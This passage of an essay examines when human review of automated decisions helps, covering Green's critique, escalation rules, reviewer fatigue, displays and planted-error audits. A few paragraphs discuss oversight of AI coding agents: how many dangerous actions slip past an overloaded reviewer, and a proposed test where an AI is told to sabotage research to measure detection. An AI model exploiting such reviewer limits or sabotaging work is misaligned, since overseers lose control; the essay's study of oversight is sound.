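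The effect on accuracy was less clear, partly because accuracy is hard to define here. A worker might send an investigator to a struggling family, which then gets help and keeps the child at home. If researchers judge the decision by whether the authorities later removed the child, this good decision counts as a false alarm. A smaller racial gap doesn't prove that decisions improved either, because workers could have narrowed it by missing children who needed help or by sparing families unnecessary investigations. The comparison was also partly hypothetical, since the county never let the tool decide alone.

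Discretion can widen racial gaps too. Green cites studies of American judges who see a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear in court. The judges often overrode recommendations to release people and tended to treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. A judge may know facts that the score leaves out, as the call workers did, but that doesn't guarantee a fairer decision.

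The argument that reviewers have facts the system lacks depends on results, unlike the argument for a hearing. If reviewers make decisions worse on average despite having more information, that information doesn't justify reviewing every decision. It might still justify reviewing some, such as those that depend on what a caller said, if reviewers are mostly right when they override the system on them.

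### Reviewing a biased machine

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers would protect people from a discriminatory system. In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from either an AI that discriminated or one that the researchers had programmed to be fair.

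Participants were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so having a person make the final decision did not prevent discrimination. Those with the fair system made less gender-biased choices, though their own biases still affected the results. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers concluded that people need guidance on when to override an AI.

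The Allegheny workers seem to have done better, possibly because they did the job every day, used one tool for years and could look beyond the score. Participants in the experiment knew only what the researchers showed them, and they had no actual applicant to worry about. Bias is also harder to see than a score that doesn't fit a family's records. A single rejected woman may have been a slightly weaker candidate than the man who got the job. A person reviewing one application at a time can't see the discrimination, because it shows only when many decisions are compared.

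### One error in thousands of cases

An unfair loan officer harms the applicants whose files they handle, while a fault in a bank's software can harm every applicant it applies to. Human mistakes vary more, and a reviewer might stop a faulty program before it does too much damage. Even a poor reviewer could help. If reviewers noticed a recurring fault in only 1% of the affected cases they reviewed, and each chance was independent, there would be a 95% chance that somebody noticed it within 300 such cases.

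In practice, reviewers' chances of noticing a fault may be far from independent. Reviewers who all trust the same incorrect record will all miss the fault. Few participants in the heart-sound experiment noticed that the AI had become less reliable. Whoever notices a fault must also be able to report it to someone who will fix the program, because correcting only the current case leaves the fault in place for the next person.

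An organisation can look for repeated errors without reviewing every decision. If a fault affects 1% of decisions, a random sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them, and an auditor can spend an hour on each case instead of a few seconds. An auditor can also compare outcomes for men and women, or for different neighbourhoods. Repeated errors are therefore a good reason for people to audit a system's decisions, even if their overrides would make individual decisions worse, but a weaker reason to have someone review every decision.

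Article 14 requires that overseers be able to interrupt a high-risk system, but an employee who can reverse one refusal usually can't suspend the software for everyone. Whoever has that power needs to know how the system is performing overall, and the organisation needs another way to do the work. If an agency has let its caseworkers go, or they have forgotten how to decide a case without a score, people stop receiving benefits when the software is switched off.

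This may justify having staff decide some cases unaided, even though they are less accurate. Suppose the machine is wrong in 10% of cases and people in 20%. If people decided a random 5% of the cases, the overall error rate would rise only from 10% to 10.5%. An agency could reasonably accept that increase to have staff who can take over, though the applicants in that 5% would face twice the usual risk of a wrong decision. Having staff decide the cases without acting on their answers would be fairer, but it takes extra work, and people might not try as hard when their answers have no effect.

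### Green's case against human oversight

Green read 41 policy documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found three approaches. The documents included laws, bills, official guidance, and policies on risk-assessment tools used in American courts and child welfare.

| Approach | Documents | Green's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting "solely" automated decisions | 20 | A nominal reviewer may be enough to escape the restriction |
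| Emphasising human discretion | 14 | People often override algorithms at the wrong times |
| Requiring "meaningful" human input | 7 | None of the documents defines it precisely, and its usual elements don't reliably improve decisions |

Green first concludes that people can't do the job these policies give them. For example, police officers in London judged matches from a live face recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were. Green also cites evidence that explanations and training don't solve the problem. Colorado has since defined meaningful review in detail, but a reviewer could meet the definition and still make decisions worse.

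The second conclusion is that these policies make bad systems acceptable. Officials can praise an algorithm for being more objective than people, then answer critics by saying that people make the final decision. According to Green, Austria's employment service, for example, called its algorithm for allocating support to jobseekers precise and objective, but also described it as merely a "second opinion".

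In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts reoffending, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences. This criticism of the court's reasoning is convincing, but it doesn't apply to advice in general. A judge can let a score change some sentences and reject it in others, so what matters is whether the judge can tell when to follow it.

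Green's claim about ability also depends on what human review is compared with. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people with an AI did better on average than people alone. A county that would otherwise rely only on its call workers could therefore gain from giving them a score and leaving the decision to them. Green accepts that algorithmic advice can make people's predictions more accurate, but objects to treating their overrides as a protection against the algorithm's errors.

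The claim that review legitimises bad systems is harder to test. Researchers would have to show that officials would have rejected or improved a system if they couldn't have promised human oversight. The Austrian example doesn't show this, because officials used human review to defend a system they already wanted. *Loomis* comes closer, because the court made the judge's discretion a condition of using the scores.

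A reviewer reduces errors most easily when the machine is often wrong, as MiDAS was. But Green would say that a government needing so many overrides should improve the algorithm or stop using it. Review is compatible with that view if it is a temporary protection while a bad system is in use, and if the agency treats frequent justified overrides as a reason to withdraw the system rather than as proof that it is safe to keep.

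### Approving the system instead

Green proposes to replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main safeguard, but doesn't want governments to let algorithms decide unsupervised. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision. If it planned to rely on reviewers, it would need evidence that they could do the job and that the algorithm improved their decisions. It would then publish the justification, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved it. An algorithm that violated fundamental rights would be rejected, whatever role people had in its decisions.

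This puts responsibility on the officials who choose a system, and would have required Michigan to show that MiDAS worked before using it to accuse anyone of fraud. An agency would also have to measure how well reviewers catch errors instead of assuming that they do. A test like the Joint Research Centre's could show, before a system launches, whether reviewers follow discriminatory advice.

One reply is that reviewers serve purposes that a test of accuracy would miss. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list several besides correcting errors, including protecting people's dignity, taking responsibility and slowing a process down. They want lawmakers to state which purposes a reviewer should serve, and to regulate the person and the machine as one system. An agency following this advice could keep a hearing officer who doesn't improve average accuracy, as long as it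 didn't present the officer as quality control. This adds to Green's proposal more than it opposes it, since both would have governments justify the reviewer's role.

Approval also takes time, and people may make worse decisions in the meantime than the algorithm would. If caseworkers are wrong 20% of the time and an algorithm would reduce this to 15%, a year's delay in an agency that makes 50,000 decisions a year causes 2,500 avoidable errors. Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how many bad systems the approval process stops. Public approval could also become a formality, particularly if the people whom the system will judge are poor, busy or unaware of it. Green designed the proposal for governments, but employers, lenders and insurers, which have no electorate to ask, make many of the decisions that Colorado and California now regulate.

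The Allegheny fault raises a more practical problem. It appeared while the tool was in use, so even a careful approval process that examined the original design could have missed it. The call workers limited some of the damage by overriding scores that looked wrong, but this didn't repair the software. Repairing it required someone to compare the displayed scores with the ones the tool should have produced.

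## How can review be arranged so that it helps?

Reviewers fail for different reasons, so a remedy for one failure may not help with another. More time helps a reviewer who has ten seconds per case, but not one who couldn't recognise the error in an hour. Some popular remedies also work less well than hoped. For example, asking people for their own judgement before they see the machine's did not help in the heart-sound experiment. Other remedies have better support, though all of them have drawbacks.

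### Sending people only some of the cases

Selective escalation is a remedy for scarce attention. It usually picks cases by how unsure the machine is and how much harm a mistake would do. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a version for content moderation. A second model estimates the probability that the first model has labelled a post correctly, and a moderator sees the post if that probability is too low. If p is the probability that the label is wrong, review is worthwhile when

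p × cost of an undetected error > cost of a review

If a review costs $2 and an undetected error costs $100, moderators should review every post with more than a 2% chance of a wrong label. This assumes that moderators are always right. If they catch only half of the errors, the threshold rises to 4%, and it rises further if they also change correct labels to wrong ones.

Suppose a machine decides 1,000 cases a day and gets 40 wrong, and a reviewer has time for 50 careful reviews of about eight minutes each. In a careful review, the reviewer corrects 80% of errors and spoils 2% of correct answers. The machine's confidence is low in 100 of the cases, which contain 24 of its errors. One case in ten is high-stakes, regardless of the machine's confidence. A wrong final answer does 20 units of harm in a high-stakes case and 1 unit in any other. Without review, the harm is 116 units a day.

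| Cases the reviewer examines | Errors left | Harm left |
|---|---|---|
| 50 at random | 39 | 114 |
| 50 high-stakes cases | 39 | 103 |
| 50 cases the machine is unsure about | 31 | 90 |
| The same, taking high-stakes cases first | 31 | 74 |
| All 1,000, at 25 seconds each | 51 | 148 |

The last row shows the result if haste lowers the catch rate to 20% and leaves the false override rate at 2%. The reviewer then does more harm than good, although the organisation can still say that a person checks everything.

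High stakes alone are a poor reason to send a case to this reviewer. The machine is wrong in only 1.8% of cases where its confidence is high, and this reviewer improves on it only when its error rate is above 2.4%. Reviewing high-confidence cases would make sense only if wrongful overrides did little harm.

Google DeepMind tested a fact-checking system that sent people only the cases where an AI was least confident (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, *Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). The task was to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI searched the web and judged each sentence up to 50 times. Its most common verdict became its answer, and the share of verdicts that matched that answer became its confidence. People recruited online judged the 280 sentences for which that share was 62% or less.

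| Who judged | Accuracy on all sentences |
|---|---|
| People alone (majority vote) | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with people judging the 280 | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing evidence the AI had found | 91.3% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall but more accurate on those 280 sentences (71.3% compared with 60.5%). This is an example of human-AI synergy, and it fits the tentative finding in Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis that people and AI do better when they divide the work.

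Without the evidence, the gain was about 30 more correct answers. Each sentence needed five or six ratings, and people managed about 25 ratings an hour, so they worked roughly two hours for each additional correct answer. The researchers chose the 62% threshold using the same sentences they used to measure the gain, which probably overstates it a little.

MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial, was a much larger test. An AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. Normally two radiologists read every scan. The trial mainly tested whether more cancers would appear between screenings. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with the AI and 1.76 without it, according to HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior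 to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026).

That is about 82 cancers compared with 93, a difference that chance could easily produce, so the reported 12% reduction is uncertain. The trial still gives good evidence that dropping most second readings did no harm. The AI also highlighted suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate*, so the trial can't show how much of any benefit came from the routing.

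### When the machine is sure and wrong

If people review only the cases where the AI has low confidence, they can't catch the errors it makes with high confidence. In the DeepMind experiment, the AI made about 236 errors, and about 125 of them were in sentences that this rule never sent to people.

A model's confidence is sometimes no help in choosing which answers to review. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) examined language models that answer questions about finance, in a setting where reviewers could check 20% of the answers. Rules based on the models' outputs selected only 7% to 25% of the confident errors for review, compared with about 20% for random selection. Rules based on the models' internal states selected 26% to 40%, which still left most of these errors unreviewed.

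*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) found a similar problem when small models passed questions to a larger model instead of a person. The researchers measured how well the small models' low confidence identified errors that the larger model could correct, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.71 for sorting texts by topic but 0.51 for multilingual reasoning. The small models were wrong on 63% to 86% of the reasoning questions they were most confident about. An organisation therefore has to test its escalation rule on its own task.

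Reserving some reviews for cases that the selection rule would never choose can also help. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. If the AI flagged every error it could detect and staff reviewed only the flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions would meet the target for payment errors. If staff also did ordinary reviews of unflagged cases, 27 would, because people can find kinds of error that the AI can't detect.

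In the example with 50 reviews a day, moving five of them to cases where the machine has high confidence would leave about one more error uncorrected each day. Reviewers would find an error in those five daily cases only about once every 11 days, but without these reviews the organisation wouldn't know how common such errors are.

### How many requests are too many?

A limit on requests to the reviewer is meant to prevent alert fatigue. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) models what happens without one. The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action until requests reach a fixed capacity. Each further request lowers the catch rate by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A guard program scores the risk of 125 possible actions by a coding agent, 83 of which are dangerous enough to need a person's approval or an outright block. The program sends the riskier actions to the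 reviewer and lets the rest run.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 requests | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 requests | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 requests | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending more requests therefore makes the outcome worse beyond a certain point. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches only 20% of dangerous actions by the 65th request, and would judge the last 60 actions at that rate. The best policy is still to send this reviewer about 80 requests, more than three times the capacity, because the guard is bad at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones. Even a tired reviewer has some chance of stopping an action that the guard would have let run.

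This result comes from a model, not a study of people, and it depends on Turan's assumption that reviewers tire. Real reviewers don't always get worse. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* reports that mammogram readers mostly improved as they worked through a batch, perhaps because they could take as long as they liked over each image. Anthropic's testers did get worse, but a limit on requests would not have helped them much, because they missed most of the dangerous commands from the start.

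A limit also needs a rule for whether cases above it wait, go through unreviewed or stay blocked. Waiting carries risks if the agent has already acted. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies measure the time from an agent's action to the monitor's flag, from the flag to a person's review, and from the review to a fix. If 60 flags a day reach a reviewer who can handle 50, the backlog after 30 working days is 300 cases, and a new flag waits six days.

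Organisations can also ask for approval less often, for instance once for a whole plan instead of at each step. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating reviewers, training them to recognise their own fatigue, and adding pauses at important moments. They base these suggestions on earlier research into automation and have not tested them on people who supervise agents.

### What to show the reviewer

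A reviewer who sees only the machine's answer has little basis for judging it except trust. Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues tested two other ways of presenting an AI's help in *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026). They asked 450 people in Germany to look through a simulated social media feed, report illegal posts and choose the law each post broke. One group saw a single suggested law with a short reason. Another saw arguments for and against several laws, with none selected in advance. A third group had no help. Each person in the first two groups reported two illegal posts, and the AI was right about one and wrong about the other.

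| | One suggestion | Arguments for and against |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right law when the AI was wrong | 46.0% | 74.0% |
| Chose the right law when the AI was right | 86.7% | 82.0% |
| Median time when the AI was right | 204 seconds | 236 seconds |

Balanced arguments protected people from the AI's mistakes, even though the researchers had given the wrong law the stronger case. They protected people most when the wrong law was plausible. When the AI was right, people with balanced arguments were slower and slightly less accurate, though the difference in accuracy could be chance. Taken at face value, the figures mean that balanced arguments give better results overall only if the AI is wrong in more than about 14% of cases. They would therefore be better suited to the doubtful cases that an escalation rule picks out than to a whole caseload.

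The experiment doesn't show that either kind of help is better than none. For the group without help, Sekwenz and colleagues report only the quality of people's written explanations, which was about the same in all three groups.

Showing reviewers an AI argument for each verdict may not help. When Jain and colleagues tried this with some of DeepMind's fact-checkers, the AI's mistakes didn't mislead them, but they were no more accurate than people without help, possibly because there was so much text that they ignored it. The only display that clearly helped showed search results and quotations from web pages, without the AI's reasoning or verdict. On the 280 difficult sentences, it raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. People who saw it did better than unaided raters when the AI's hidden verdict was right and no worse when it was wrong. Adding the reasoning and verdict helped even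 more when the AI was right, but made people less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong.

These benefits may not last. In a later round, after more practice, the raters' unaided accuracy on all the sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence no longer helped them, and a display that included the AI's verdict and confidence made them less accurate. Practice may also explain part of the earlier 91.3%, because people from previous rounds could participate. An organisation that chooses a display for new reviewers should test it again once they have experience.

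### Planting known errors

Airport screeners almost never see a real bomb, so airports show them fake threats. In threat image projection, software inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a passenger's bag. The screener decides whether the bag is safe and then learns whether the threat was a test. This makes threats seem more common and gives the airport a record of how many inserted threats each screener finds. Under EU rules, screeners who find too few must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

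*How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that screeners at one European airport found 88% of the fake threats projected onto X-ray images of baggage. But 51 screeners who rated a sample of these images judged about 34% to be unrealistic, for instance because a gun seemed to pass through a shoe or lay where no terrorist would hide it. When the threat was projected onto loose items in a tray, they judged 65% to be unrealistic. If screeners learn to spot the fakes, the 88% overstates the share of real weapons they would find.

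Planting also helps people find real targets, but the benefit is limited. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, planting raised the share of rare targets that people found from 68.0% to 75.6% without causing more false alarms. However, people had a third more images to search, because one in four was a plant. In another experiment, people looked for two different letters but the plants contained only one of them, and people got better at finding only that letter. Planted errors should therefore resemble the errors an organisation fears, and they can't prepare reviewers for kinds of error that nobody has thought of.

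The same method can test people who check an AI, as Anthropic's experiment did. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* recommends that AI developers measure how many planted flaws get past both their automatic monitors and human reviewers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes a harder test, in which a company tells an AI to sabotage research in a controlled copy of its systems and counts how many attempts its oversight detects. It rates the test's feasibility as low to moderate, partly because the copy has to resemble the company's real work.

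An organisation can test a reviewer by planting errors in the workload, which takes less reviewing than waiting for natural errors. About 100 planted errors are enough to measure the share the reviewer catches to within ten percentage points. At two a day, in a workload of 50 reviews a day, that takes ten weeks and 4% of the reviewer's time. If the machine was wrong in 1% of cases, finding as many natural errors would take about 10,000 careful reviews. The organisation must make sure that a planted action can't take effect even if the reviewer approves it.

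### Limiting what one person can release

Better displays and planted tests do little against an attacker who can choose which employee to deceive. Restricting most reviewers to veto power helps more, but someone still has to release the requests that the machine blocks by mistake.

A reviewer can confirm a request through a separate channel before releasing anything. For example, an employee who gets a payment order on a video call can hang up and ring the executive on a number from the company directory. The employee then doesn't have to judge whether a face or a story is genuine, and an attacker would have to control both channels. Similarly, a programmer can list the files a command would delete instead of relying on the agent's description.

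In the earlier example, staff who released 10% of blocked attacks raised the share that got through from 1% to 10.9%. If every release also needed confirmation, and attackers could fake that confirmation 5% of the time, the share would be about 1.5%. If staff also skipped the confirmation for one in five releases, it would be 3.4%. Clorox alleges that its help desk skipped such a check, so it is safer if the software cannot complete a release until someone has recorded the confirmation.

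Confirmation takes time and annoys customers with urgent problems. It also fails if the person contacted has been deceived too, as Coinbase's customers were. The Arup case suggests that such calls are worth making, but one case can't show how many frauds they would stop.

### Auditing agreements as well as overrides

Organisations tend to look at overrides because disagreement draws attention. But the errors reviewers missed are among the cases where they agreed with the machine.

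Suppose a reviewer overrides 100 of 10,000 decisions, and auditors find that 80 of the overrides were right. The auditors then re-examine a random 300 of the 9,900 agreements and find nine errors, which suggests about 297 errors among all the agreements. The machine therefore made about 377 errors, and the reviewer caught only about 21% of them. Because the sample contained only nine errors, the true catch rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 37%, but even at 37% the reviewer would have missed most of the errors.

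The auditors should decide each case without seeing the earlier answers, or they may repeat the same mistakes. They also need much more time per case than the reviewer had. Auditing the 300 agreements at half an hour each would take 150 hours.

### What to measure before adding or removing a reviewer

An organisation needs four measurements, and it can collect all of them in a trial before the reviewers' decisions take effect.

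| Measurement | How to get it | What it helps decide |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Planted errors, and audits of agreements | Whether review prevents enough harm |
| False override rate | Audits of overrides | Whether review spoils more than it corrects |
| Time per case | Records of how long cases stay open, checked by observation | How many cases each person can handle |
| Overlap with the machine's errors | Reviewers judge a sample without seeing the machine's answers | Whether this reviewer can add much at all |

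The reviewer in the audit example wrongly overrode 20 of about 9,600 correct answers, or 0.2%. This cautious reviewer misses most errors but still reduces the total number of errors by 60. If each review takes two minutes, the 10,000 reviews take 333 hours, or about five and a half hours for each error avoided. That would be little time to spend avoiding a missed tumour, but a lot to spend avoiding a mislabelled comment.

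Overlap between the reviewers' errors and the machine's helps to explain a low catch rate. Suppose reviewers working without the machine's answers also get wrong 60% of the cases it gets wrong. They could then be expected to catch at most about 40% of its errors. If they catch 21% when they see its answers, a better display or more time might recover some of the difference. To catch much more than 40%, the organisation would need reviewers with different knowledge, or would need to give its current reviewers information the machine lacks.

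Low figures on all four measures don't always mean that the reviewer should be removed. Gaube and colleagues distinguish detecting errors from handover, in which a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. A reviewer who catches few errors may still be the only person able to do the work when the system fails. To find out, the organisation has to switch the system off for an afternoon and measure how well people do the work without it.
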